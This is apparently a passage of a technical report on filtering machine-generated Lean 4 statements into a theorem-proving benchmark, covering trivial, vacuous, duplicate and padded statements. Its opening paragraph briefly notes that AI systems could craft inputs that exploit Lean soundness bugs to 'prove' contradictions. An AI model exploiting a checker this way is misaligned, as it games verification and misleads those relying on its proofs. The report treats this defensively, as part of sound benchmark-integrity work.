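In version 4.34, Lean's developers fixed three ways to prove a contradiction, all of which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference notes that each requires a deliberately constructed input. Strong AI systems may construct such inputs, so a patched or independent checker should examine every proof they submit, even if the tactics stay at an older version.

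A reasonable compromise on portfolio width is to use the widest portfolio that the pinned version offers, run every tactic even after one has succeeded, and log the results. The log then shows which statements a narrower portfolio would have kept. Stopping at the first success also makes the early tactics look stronger than they are. For instance, `omega` can prove n ≤ n + 1, but the pipeline in *Beyond Correctness* records the statement as closed by `norm_num`, which ran earlier.

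### A test on 24 theorems

*Beyond Correctness* reports a small test of its six-tactic portfolio in Lean 4.29. The 24 statements were mostly known theorems that the author had chosen, with some trivial ones included on purpose, and one came from a language model. The portfolio closed six:

| Statement | First tactic to close it |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | `decide` |
| n + 0 = n | `norm_num` |
| n ≤ n + 1 | `norm_num` |
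| If n is even, then n + 0 is even | `norm_num` |
| The sum of four even numbers is even | `aesop` |
| A language model's "original" theorem about even numbers | `aesop` |

The author had decided beforehand whether 22 of the 24 statements should count as trivial, and the portfolio's results matched all 22 decisions. This is weak evidence of accuracy. Even if the 22 had been a random sample, a filter that misclassifies 12% of statements would have a 6% chance of classifying them all correctly. The 25% share of trivial statements can't be used to estimate the share in a generator's output, because the author picked the mix.

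The more useful result concerns the theorem that a connected graph without cycles is a tree. The portfolio did not close it in this test, but `tauto` had closed it in earlier runs, when the Lean statement used a different definition. If "tree" means "connected and without cycles", then unfolding the definition leaves this:

```lean
example {V : Type*} (G : SimpleGraph V)
    (h₁ : G.Connected) (h₂ : G.IsAcyclic) :
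    G.Connected ∧ G.IsAcyclic := by tauto
```

The proof only repeats the two hypotheses. If "tree" instead means that exactly one path joins any two vertices, the theorem needs an argument about paths and cycles. The author treats the earlier `tauto` result as a false positive because the informal theorem is not trivial. For a test item, though, the result is correct, because a prover receives only the formal statement.

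More complicated wording can also keep a tactic from finishing within its time limit. `aesop` closed the theorem about four even numbers within its 30-second limit here, but in an earlier run it took more than ten times its limit on a more complicated version.

### What survival rules out

A statement survives this filter when a fixed list of tactics fails on it within a fixed budget. Survival is not evidence that the statement is true, since every false statement survives unless the tactics prove its negation. It is not strong evidence that the statement is false either, because, as Bourigault and colleagues point out, a proof search can also fail because of a missing library fact or a time limit.

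Survivors can also be easy. One of the 18 in *Beyond Correctness* says that the first n odd numbers add up to n². None of the six tactics carries out the induction it needs, but a person or a prover can write it in three lines:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

A few short combinations of tactics, such as induction followed by `simp`, are probably worth adding to the portfolio. But there are far too many to list, and trying them systematically amounts to running a weak prover, so it makes more sense to run a stronger one and measure how often it succeeds.

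Another statement that passes this filter is that n is even if and only if 2 divides n. Mathlib already has this as `even_iff_two_dvd`, so a prover only needs to cite that lemma.

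## Removing vacuous statements and accidents of Lean encoding

A statement that survives the tactic portfolio can still be vacuous, because finding the contradiction in its hypotheses may take more than one tactic call. It can also be false or easy only because of the values Lean assigns to expressions such as 1/0. Neither fault produces a compiler error, so each needs its own check.

### Two tests for vacuity

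The *contradiction test* keeps the hypotheses of a statement, replaces its conclusion with `False`, and tries to prove the result. The *witness test* tries to exhibit values that satisfy all the hypotheses. For the hypotheses "n is odd" and "n is greater than 5", they look like this:

```lean
-- Contradiction test
example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Odd n) (h₂ : 5 < n) : False := by sorry

-- Witness test
example : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ 5 < n := ⟨7, ⟨3, rfl⟩, by norm_num⟩
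```

A proof of `False` from a statement's hypotheses shows that the statement is vacuous. Failing to find one is inconclusive, since a stronger prover might have succeeded. Only the witness test can show that a statement is not vacuous. For example, once Lean has checked that 7 is odd and greater than 5, `False` cannot be derived from those hypotheses, assuming Lean is consistent.

To show that a statement isn't vacuous, a single witness has to satisfy all its hypotheses. For example, n < 3 and n > 5 each have solutions but no common one. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, lets AI agents report this fault by proving that each specification in a set can be met but that no program meets all of them. Assumptions in square brackets count as hypotheses too. A generated statement can assume a finite field of characteristic zero, which doesn't exist.

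Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, ran the contradiction test on machine translations of competition problems. They discarded a statement if their model could derive `False` from its hypotheses or rated it as low quality. One translation, for example, assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, which fails at z = 1. At least 20% of the statements they kept were incorrect. The contradiction test cannot remove false statements, because a counterexample to a statement satisfies all its hypotheses, so the hypotheses cannot contradict each other.

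A false statement is easy to confuse with a vacuous one, whose premises contradict each other. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated statement that four distinct primes add up to 190, and calls its premises contradictory because the sum must be 17. If 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy all the premises, as they seem to, the statement is false rather than vacuous. Proving from the premises that the sum is not 190 would not show which fault it has, because contradictory premises would imply that too. Finding four primes that satisfy all the premises, but do not add up to 190, would show that it is false.

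The item about a repeating word, described earlier, comes from an old version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. It assumes that N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive n, and it tries to say that N is the word's shortest period:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')            -- original
(hW' : ∀ N' : ℕ, 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N')  -- repaired
```

The original hypothesis cannot be satisfied because it covers N' = 0, and every word has period 0. `omega` cannot find this contradiction because it does not use the definition of `Periodic`. A witness search would have exposed the problem quickly, since the obvious candidate, n = 1 and N = 3 with the word "aabaab…", fails only at N' = 0. It satisfies the repaired hypotheses.

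Finding one witness may not be enough, because a hypothesis may hold only in a trivial case. For example, the hypothesis 2n ≤ n on a natural number holds only for n = 0. The builder should therefore look for a second witness, preferably one that is not zero, an empty set or a one-element group.

### When neither test succeeds

Both tests may fail for hypotheses about analysis or infinite structures. The formula about zeros of Fresnel integrals from *Beyond LLM Judge* is an example. Its hypotheses describe a sequence that lists all the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane in order of increasing real part, whereas the source orders them by absolute value. No such sequence exists, because some zeros have positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. A search over small values would not show this, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the statement.

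In such cases the builder can do the following.

1. Remove one hypothesis at a time and repeat the witness test. If a witness appears only when a particular hypothesis is gone, that hypothesis is the one to examine.
2. Give a strong prover both tests as a pair, with the same budget for each.
3. If the pair is still open, keep the statement but record that nobody has shown it to be non-vacuous.
4. Return to the record when a prover settles the item.

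Refuting the whole statement shows that its hypotheses can be satisfied, because some values must satisfy them and violate the conclusion. A proof leaves this open, since it may rest on a contradiction in the hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* checks for such a contradiction by replacing the conclusion with an opaque proposition, about which Lean knows nothing, and recompiling the same proof. If it compiles, the hypotheses are contradictory, because the same steps would prove any conclusion. If it fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory, because the proof may have opened with a step that fits only the original conclusion.

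The vacuity checks in that paper flagged 12 of 617 statements from research-level formalization projects, and reviewers confirmed faults in four. The checks also flag goals that `simp` or `rfl` (proof by unfolding definitions) closes, which may explain many of the other eight flags.

A vacuous statement still poses a real problem if the contradiction in its hypotheses is hard to find, but its conclusion is a distraction. The builder can make it a sound item by rewriting it as "no object satisfies these hypotheses".

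Statements can also be empty because of their conclusions, and neither test detects that. *Sage* (2026) gives two patterns that arise when a model translates a question without knowing the answer. "Does such an n exist?" becomes "such an n exists or it does not", which is true by the law of excluded middle. "Which x have property P?" becomes this:

```lean
example {α : Type*} (P : α → Prop) : ∃ S : Set α, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ P x :=
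  ⟨{x | P x}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The proof only names the set of all x with property P and involves no mathematics. A tactic that cannot guess the set will miss the proof, so this pattern is worth adding to the filter as a template. The frequency of vacuous statements depends heavily on the model. In *Lean-GAP*, six systems translated algebra exercises, and a language-model judge called between 1.3% and 20.2% of each system's translations vacuous.

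### Functions that return a value for every input

Functions in Lean return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which a mathematician would call the result undefined. Mathlib's authors therefore chose default values:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : Real.sqrt (-1) = 0 := Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos (by norm_num)
```

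The result of a subtraction in Lean depends on the type. Lean's *Natural numbers* page gives 5 − 10 as 0 in the natural numbers and −5 in the integers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 10 / 4 is 2.

These conventions can make a reasonable-looking statement false. The converse of this report's first example says that if 8 divides n² − 1, then n is odd:

```lean
theorem odd_of_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1) : Odd n := by sorry
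```

This is true for integers but fails for natural numbers at n = 0, where 0 − 1 is 0 and 8 divides 0. The conventions can also make a statement true by accident, as in the last column here.

| Convention | False because of it | True because of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 = 0 in ℕ | (a − b) + b = a fails at a = 0, b = 1 | n − n² = 0 |
| x / 0 = 0 in ℝ | x / x = 1 fails at x = 0 | 1 / (x − x) = 0 |
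| √x = 0 for x < 0 | (√x)² = x fails at x = −1 | √(−x²) = 0 |

Lean's encoding can make a schoolbook identity look harder than it is. The identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² holds in the natural numbers even when a < b, since both sides are then 0. But a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* shows that the tactic `ring`, which proves the identity for integers, fails when the variables are natural numbers.

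The default values are not always 0. Mathlib defines log x as log |x| for negative x, and its arcsine of 2 is π/2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues incorrectly list 0 as the value of the logarithm for negative numbers and of arcsine outside [−1, 1]. A checker should use the values from the pinned version of Mathlib.

Lean users accept such conventions because they can then leave out side conditions. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2020), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even at c = 0, and that it would fail if a/0 were 37. His remark suggests testing whether a statement depends on the convention by replacing a/b with an unspecified function that equals a/b whenever b ≠ 0, then trying to prove the statement again. If the proof goes through, the value at zero does not matter. Buzzard's identity fails this test, but it is a good statement when c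 ≠ 0. Failure is therefore a reason to add the missing condition and recheck the statement rather than delete it.

### Unused variables and inserted parameters

An unused variable in a Lean statement often means that a condition is missing. A thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) discusses a benchmark item that should say that infinitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q² of a given real number. The Lean version says that such a fraction exists for every positive n, but n does not appear in the inequality. The same fraction can therefore be used for every n, so the statement requires only one fraction and, if true, is far easier to prove.

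The type of an unused variable can affect whether a statement is true. `Fin 0` is the type of natural numbers below 0, which has no elements. A theorem that begins "for every x in `Fin 0`" is vacuous even if x never appears again, and one that begins "there is an x in `Fin 0`" is false.

Lean can also add variables that the generator never declared. With the option `autoImplicit` on, Lean turns certain undeclared names into parameters of the theorem instead of reporting an error. Suppose a model means to say that every function from the real numbers to the natural numbers takes some value twice, but types `R` instead of `ℝ`:

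```lean
set_option autoImplicit true in
theorem slip (f : R → ℕ) : ∃ x y : R, x ≠ y ∧ f x = f y := by sorry
```

The intended statement is true because there are more real numbers than natural numbers. In the compiled statement, `R` is an arbitrary type, and a type with a single element is a counterexample. Inserted parameters often make a true statement false in this way, because the theorem must then hold for every value of a name that was meant to have one meaning.

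Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend `set_option autoImplicit false` in every benchmark file, which turns such slips into compile errors. Eric Wieser proposed the same default for Mathlib in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), describing complaints that `autoImplicit` was a "repeated footgun". A test set in its own project needs its own setting.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for these faults in 13 released versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Nearly all the statements are translations of human-written problems. Their checkers first match a pattern, such as a subtraction of natural numbers. The checkers then construct the *guard*, the condition under which the expression has its usual meaning, and try to prove it from the statement's hypotheses with `assumption`, `simp` and `omega`. They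 report a finding only if the proof fails. For n − 1 with the hypothesis 0 < n, the guard is 1 ≤ n, which `omega` proves, so the checker reports nothing.

The checker's warnings can be wrong. In `odd_sq`, the guard for n² − 1 is 1 ≤ n², which holds because n is odd. But `omega` does not handle `Odd`, so the checker may well give a false warning here.

Across 10,318 entries, the checkers produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 divisions by a possible zero and 796 subtractions that might be cut off at 0. Only 398 findings (8%) came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Half of these (199) were axioms declared in the files of ProverBench. An axiom is a serious fault because a prover can cite it, but it does not show that the item itself is false or vacuous. The totals are not error rates, and they count some problems repeatedly because seven of the 13 versions are versions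 of miniF2F.

The certificates also miss most false statements. The checkers certified five faults in the original ProofNet, which has 371 items. *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean proofs, a language-model judge and human review, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements (28%) were false. One likely reason is that the counterexample checker of Ammanamanchi and colleagues handles only claims that Lean can decide by computation and small finite ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10. ProofNet's problems come from analysis, algebra and topology, where counterexamples are rarely of that kind. Their vacuity checker only tries to refute the hypotheses, using `omega` and `simp`, and does not search for a witness that satisfies them, so a statement it does not flag may still be vacuous.

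They used language models as reviewers in two ways, one of which was to sort real warnings from false alarms. They tested this on 55 warnings labelled by hand. Of the warnings Gemini 3.0 Flash called real, 89% were real (a precision of 0.89), and it recognized 86% of the real warnings (a recall of 0.86). This is less impressive than it sounds, because 42 of the 55 warnings were real, so calling all of them real would have given a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1.

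The other use was to compare each Lean statement with its informal source. On 92 problems, with six questions about each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.87, and GPT-5.2 had 0.24 and 0.91. About seven in ten of the errors Claude reported were therefore not errors of the kind it named. Of the six kinds of error, the one that includes contradictory premises was Claude's weakest and GPT-5.2's second weakest. Invented statements have no source to compare with, so this kind of review does not apply to them, but the result is another reason not to rely on a model's reading to detect vacuity.

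The repair test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, described earlier, shows how such faults affect scores. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 3 of the 20 statements and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2, where both had proved none before. With only 20 items, these results are weak evidence of how hard the corrected statements are. The earlier zeros matter more, because they were inevitable and unprovable items lower a prover's score whatever its ability. If 20 of a test's 100 items are unprovable and a prover can prove half of the rest, it scores 40% instead of 50%.

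Faults can also raise scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran provers on a corrected version of ProofNet that repairs weakened statements, pass rates fell. Faults that raise scores can partly cancel those that lower them, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the items are sound.

### Odd statements worth keeping

In a translated benchmark, a missing guard usually means that the formal statement differs from its source. An invented statement has no source, so the builder can add the guard and examine what remains. The changed statement then has to go through the earlier filters again.

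| Result of adding the guards | What to do |
|---|---|
| The hypotheses become contradictory | Drop the statement |
| A tactic closes the guarded version | Drop it as trivial |
| The original is false only where a guard fails | Keep the guarded version |
| Both versions pass every filter | Keep the guarded version, or the original if the default value is harmless |

For example, 1/(x − x) = 0 needs the guard x − x ≠ 0, which no x satisfies, so the statement was only about a default value. For `odd_of_dvd`, the guard 1 ≤ n² removes the one bad case, n = 0, and leaves a true theorem, though probably one too easy to keep. Guards are harder to write when functions are nested. A user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) defined partial versions of division and square root. Lean can then use these to prove that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1.

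Some default values are harmless. Mathlib's `Nat.card` gives an infinite group the size 0, and the theorem that the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group still holds because every number divides 0. Adding the hypothesis "the group is finite" would make such a statement more conventional but not a better test.

The hardest cases are statements that depend on a default value but still take real work to prove. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects theorems that are true only because of Lean's conventions. One of them, already in Mathlib, gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Proving it takes some analysis, but the result is a fact about Mathlib's definition, and a later version could change that definition and make the statement false. Such statements belong in a test of Lean fluency but are better left out of a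 test of mathematical ability, because a reader of the scores would not expect them there.

Strangeness alone is no reason to drop a statement. In *Ground False*, another 100 of the 367 ProofNet statements (27%) did not match their sources but were not false. If a machine had invented them, they would deserve the same treatment as any other candidates. A generated statement may use an unusual bound or combine two conditions that nobody has studied together. A prover still has to reason about it if it has an ordinary witness, its truth or falsity does not depend on a default value, and the tactic portfolio does not settle it.

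## Removing duplicates and artificially complicated statements

A statement can pass all the earlier checks and still add almost nothing to a test set because it repeats a problem already in the set. Generators that vary existing theorems produce many such statements. For instance, a prover that handles commutators well will probably prove many of the 108 statements that Onda and colleagues kept from their commutator file.

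### How duplicates inflate the sample size

The usual error bars on a score assume that the items are independent. When items come in clusters of similar statements, results within a cluster tend to agree, so the set provides less information than the same number of independent items would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the share of the variance in results that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect.

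Suppose a test has 1,000 items in 50 clusters of 20, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, so the test is only as informative as 95 independent items. For a prover that scores 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points instead of ±3.

Real cases can be worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with some 5,000 questions, about 45 generated from each rule. ρ averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which leaves an effective sample of about 130. Accounting for this widens the confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models. Lean statements from one seed file are probably less alike than that, but a builder should measure ρ rather than assume it is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. For generated statements,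 the seed file is a natural cluster.

A problem that appears 100 times counts 100 times in the average score, and wider error bars do not correct this. So the builder should remove duplicates first, then adjust for the remaining similarity.

### Four tests for duplicates

| Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text match after renaming variables | The same statement with `m` for `n` | The same hypotheses in another order |
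| `exact?` | The case a = b of an earlier statement about all a and b | A special case that needs an extra condition proved first |
| Embedding similarity | Rewordings with different library terms | The difference between `n < 5` and `n ≤ 5` |
| Cheap proofs of implication both ways | Two forms of one claim | Different claims with the same proof idea |

Lean ignores the names of bound variables when it compares processed statements, so a program can find exact copies by comparing their hashes. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports such a search on 20,554 statements from Lean Workbook, a collection of human-written problems translated by machine. About a third of the statements (6,935) were duplicates apart from variable names. Looser text comparisons removed another 2,651.

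Putting statements into a standard form before comparing them catches more duplicates. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) describes a tool that does this for 286,264 statements from Mathlib and Lean's other core libraries. The tool found 1,747 redundant proofs, including 1,226 for which Mathlib's existing duplicate checker had found no matching pair.

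Kasaura and colleagues run the `exact?` search with all of Mathlib, their growing library and the earlier conjectures available. It removes copies, but it removes special cases only if the general statement came first. Running it again at the end, with each statement tested against all the others, catches special cases that came before the general statement. The builder should remove one statement at a time in this final pass, because otherwise two equivalent statements could both be removed.

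`exact?` can also cite false conjectures, which can make the filter discard true statements. Suppose an earlier conjecture is that every intersection of open sets is open, which is false in general. `exact?` can use it to prove the true special case for finite spaces, and the filter then discards that case. The log should therefore record which conjecture closed each goal, so that the builder can restore the discarded statement if a prover later refutes that conjecture.

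A search of Mathlib also reveals little about the published literature. *Beyond Correctness* describes a search for 12 older results that researchers had unknowingly repeated in later papers. The two indexes searched, which hold a combined 17 million statements, contained none of the 12.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and statements on similar subjects get similar lists. Comparing these lists is useful for finding possible duplicates but unreliable for confirming them. `odd_sq` and `every_sq` from the start of this report differ by one hypothesis and would probably get similar lists, yet one is true and the other false. *ProofEvolve* does not use embeddings to remove duplicates because chains of matches can join distinct theorems. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three land in one cluster. Its text-based search found 2.36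 million candidate pairs, and stricter tests confirmed only 26,330 of them, about 1%.

**Mutual implication.** If each of two statements follows easily from the other, a test needs only one of them. Here are two forms of `odd_sq`:

```lean
example (h : ∀ n : ℕ, Odd n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1) (k : ℕ) :
    8 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1 := h (2 * k + 1) ⟨k, rfl⟩

example (h : ∀ k : ℕ, 8 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1) (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) :
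    8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact h k
```

The proofs used to check whether two statements are equivalent have to be simple, because any two true theorems imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, since a prover can prove each one and ignore the other. A stronger prover therefore accepts more unrelated pairs. An existing checker, BEq+, restricts the proof search but still accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled as a challenge. Their own program allows only a few kinds of step, such as logical rearrangement and rewriting with the library's equations, and it accepted none. On a benchmark of machine translations paired with reference statements, it recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, so a failed check is weak evidence that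 two statements differ. *ITPEval* (2026) also makes this point about this type of test.

Unrelated pairs should be mistaken for duplicates less often among generated conjectures that have survived the tactic portfolio. A proof of "P implies Q" that ignores P is a proof of Q. If the portfolio could not prove Q or refute P, a proof of the implication by the same tactics within the same time probably uses P. For tasks that accept disproofs, the builder should also compare each statement with the negations of the others, because P and "not P" are then the same task.

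Checking every pair of statements for equivalence would take too long. The 3,776 statements that passed Onda and colleagues' filters form 7.1 million pairs. Li and colleagues' program took 30.5 seconds on average for an equivalent pair. At that rate, checking them all would take about 60,000 hours on a laptop. Checking only each statement's ten nearest neighbours by embedding would take at most 320 hours.

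None of the four tests detects when different claims share a proof idea. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a check that strips names and constants from finished proofs and compares the remaining sequences of tactics. Even this check can mislead, because the idea may be inside a library lemma that the Lean proof cites. In *Beyond Correctness*, Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes both became citations of the same Mathlib theorem. Unresolved items have no proof to compare, so the cluster adjustment has to account for their similarity.

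### Difficulty without an idea

A statement can also be hard merely because it is long and tangled. This one is `odd_sq` with two irrelevant alternatives:

```lean
theorem padded (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) :
    (n ^ 3 + 5 * n < 40 ∧ n ≠ 3) ∨ 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 ∨
      Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by sorry
```

The disjunction is weaker than `odd_sq`, but a prover has to work out which alternative to prove. With dozens of alternatives, the search could fail even though the proof requires no deeper mathematics.

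Selecting for difficulty encourages artificially complicated statements. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) trained a conjecturer to write problems that a solver could prove only sometimes. Without a check on quality, over 80% of the problems' conclusions eventually contained an "or", compared with less than 10% in the machine-translated human problems it started from. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. A test builder who keeps whatever provers fail to prove also selects for artificial complexity.

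Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, the Self-play Theorem Prover, use an "elegancy" filter against this. Among conjectures that their prover proved in some but at most a quarter of its attempts, they compute

elegance = length of the shortest proof found / length of the statement

and drop the lowest 20%. A statement of length 60 whose shortest proof has length 240 scores 4. A statement of length 400 with a proof of length 120 scores 0.3 and is a likely candidate for removal, because so long a statement with so short a proof is probably padded.

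The ratio is a crude measure. It penalizes a statement with a clever short proof and favours one that needs a long, mechanical case analysis. It also depends on the prover, which may find a shorter proof if given more attempts. Because the cutoff is relative, the filter drops about a fifth of any batch, whatever its quality. Dong and Ma used the filter to choose training data, where losing some good statements does little harm.

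For a test builder, the filter's main limitation is that it needs an item's shortest proof to compute a score, so it can't score unresolved items. If the builder treated missing scores as low, the filter would delete the items most likely to challenge a strong prover.

A check based only on the statement avoids this problem. Bailey and colleagues had a language model rate each conjecture for relevance to a target problem, redundant hypotheses and complexity of the conclusion. A conjecture whose conclusion contained several unrelated alternatives scored zero overall. This kept the share of "or" conclusions near its starting level. The projected share of target problems solved rose only from 65.5% to 67.1%, little more than the projection's 1.1-point uncertainty. The evidence that the rating prevents padding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds useful problems. A builder with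 no target problem could use only the redundancy and complexity ratings, and set aside low-rated conjectures for review.

### Keeping a spread of topics

A set without duplicates or padding may still be mostly about one topic. In Dong and Ma's early experiments, the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when its starting statements included number theory, so they reweighted the selected conjectures to match the unproved statements in Lean Workbook.

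The method sets weights that minimize the Wasserstein distance between the two collections. This distance is the smallest total penalty for moving the weight of one collection onto the other, with a smaller penalty for moves between statements with similar embeddings. In Dong and Ma's formulation, each reference statement's share of the weight goes to the most similar conjecture.

Suppose the reference set has five inequalities, three statements from number theory and two from calculus, and the generator produces eight inequalities and one conjecture from each of the other two topics. If the embeddings separate the topics, the number theory conjecture gets 30% of the weight, the calculus conjecture gets 20%, and the eight inequalities share the other 50%.

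That is reasonable for training, but a test score would depend heavily on two items. For independent items with weights *w* that add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1 / Σ*w*², which here is at most 5.6 instead of 10. A test builder would do better to use the weights to see what is missing and generate more number theory and calculus. The result also inherits the biases of the reference set, and Lean Workbook contains many inequalities.

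Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, define diversity without topic labels. They link two theorems if every prover in a given class succeeds on both at nearly the same rate, then count how many theorems lie within a few links of those a prover can already prove, so six proved theorems close together in this network give a lower count than six spread across it. Their work is theoretical, but it suggests clustering test items by whether provers tend to succeed on them together.

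### The Dalmatian heuristic

One conjecture from Dong and Ma states that the remainder of *x*ⁿ − 1 on division by *x* − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the bound is true but needlessly weak. Graph-theory programs have long used Siemion Fajtlowicz's Dalmatian heuristic to filter out weak bounds. As described in *The Optimist* (2024), the heuristic keeps a new bound only if it holds for every stored object and is strictly better than all the bounds kept so far on at least one of those objects.

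For example, take upper bounds on the independence number α of a graph, the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. The stored objects are a triangle, a star with three leaves and a path with four vertices. Let *n* be the number of vertices, *m* the number of edges, δ the smallest number of edges at any vertex, and ν the size of the largest set of edges with no two sharing an endpoint. The program considers the bounds in the order shown.

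| Bound | Triangle (α = 1) | Star (α = 3) | Path (α = 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ *n* − 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Keep for now |
| α ≤ *m* | 3 | 3 | 3 | Reject: never better |
| α ≤ *n*/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | Reject: false for the star |
| α ≤ *n* − ν | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep: better on the path |
| α ≤ *n* − δ | 1 | 3 | 3 | Keep: better on the triangle |

Once the program keeps *n* − ν, the bound *n* − 1 is no longer the best on any object. The program removes *n* − 1 from the list but stores it in case someone refutes the newer bound. The two remaining bounds together give the exact value of α on all three graphs. The procedure in *Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data* (2020) then stops generating, since no other valid bound could be tighter on any of them.

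The heuristic does not need a proof, so it works on unresolved conjectures. But it applies only to bounds on the same quantity, and it needs objects for which a program can compute both sides. The result also depends on which objects are stored. If the star had been the only one, the heuristic would have kept *n* − 1 and excluded both better bounds. A bound that holds for every stored object may still fail on another, so *AutoGraphForge* also searches for counterexamples.

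The tests in this section detect repetition, padding, narrow coverage and weak bounds, not mathematical interest, so a statement can pass them all and still be dull. *AutoGraphForge* combines the Dalmatian heuristic with a table of 559 known relations and a check for bounds that follow from them. Of the 100 highest-ranked conjectures that passed these filters, 49 were still rediscoveries of known results, two followed from stronger conjectures that also passed, and one had an unnecessary hypothesis. Another conjecture that passed concerns bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two groups with edges only between them. It states that the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex is at most the annihilation number, a quantity computed from the vertex degrees. This result was missing from the table, but the program's author proved it in a few lines from classical theorems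 and does not consider it deep.

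## Sorting true statements from false ones

A statement can pass the earlier filters and still be false, because those filters catch only false statements that a single tactic or a quick search can refute. A builder sorts the remaining statements by negating each one, searching for counterexamples, and then running a prover on both the statement and its negation. Some statements stay unresolved, but the builder can still estimate how many of them are true.

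### Forming the negation

Take the false conjecture that every odd number above 1 is prime. Its negation covers the variable and both hypotheses:

```lean
def OddPrime : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, Odd n → 1 < n → Nat.Prime n

theorem not_oddPrime : ¬ OddPrime := by
  intro h
  have h9 := h 9 ⟨4, rfl⟩ (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h9
```

Refuting a statement of the form "for all x, H implies C" requires an x for which H holds and C fails. For example, 9 refutes "every odd number greater than 1 is prime" because it is odd and greater than 1 but not prime.

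The common mistake, negating only the conclusion, looks like this:

```lean
theorem wrong_negation (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Odd n) (h₂ : 1 < n) :
    ¬ Nat.Prime n := by sorry
```

This means that no odd number above 1 is prime, which is false because 3 is prime. A prover given `OddPrime` and `wrong_negation` would use up its budget trying to prove two false statements, and the builder would record an easily refuted conjecture as unresolved.

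| Values that satisfy the hypotheses | Conjecture | Correct negation | Wrong negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion holds for all of them | True | False | False |
| It holds for some and fails for others | False | True | False |
| It fails for all of them | False | True | True |
| There are none | True | False | True |

The second row matters most in practice, because a statement that lacks a hypothesis usually holds for some values and fails for others.

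Storing each item as a named proposition, like `OddPrime` above, prevents the mistake. The two tasks are then `OddPrime` and `¬ OddPrime`, so nobody has to rewrite the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend such definitions. The definition should also include assumptions in square brackets, such as `[Group G]`.

Once the definition is unfolded, the tactic `push_neg` turns the negation into "there is an n that is odd, greater than 1 and not prime". This version is worth giving to provers as well, since their training data probably contains few theorems that begin with "not for all".

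### Searching for counterexamples

Testing a statement on specific values takes less compute than the other methods. Lean's `plausible` tactic tests the statement on random values of its variables, using 100 samples by default. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a similar tool called Quickcheck. When `plausible` finds no counterexample, it closes the goal with `sorry`, so a script that checks only for errors could count the statement as proved.

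Testing random values and testing small values in order can reveal different counterexamples. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so checking the first 40 cases of "n² + n + 41 is always prime" finds no counterexample. But 14 of the first 100 values of n give a composite number, and 20 random draws from that range would hit one about 95% of the time. The statement `odd_of_dvd` from earlier fails only at n = 0, which 20 random draws would probably miss but a search starting from 0 finds at once. Running both searches usually takes seconds.

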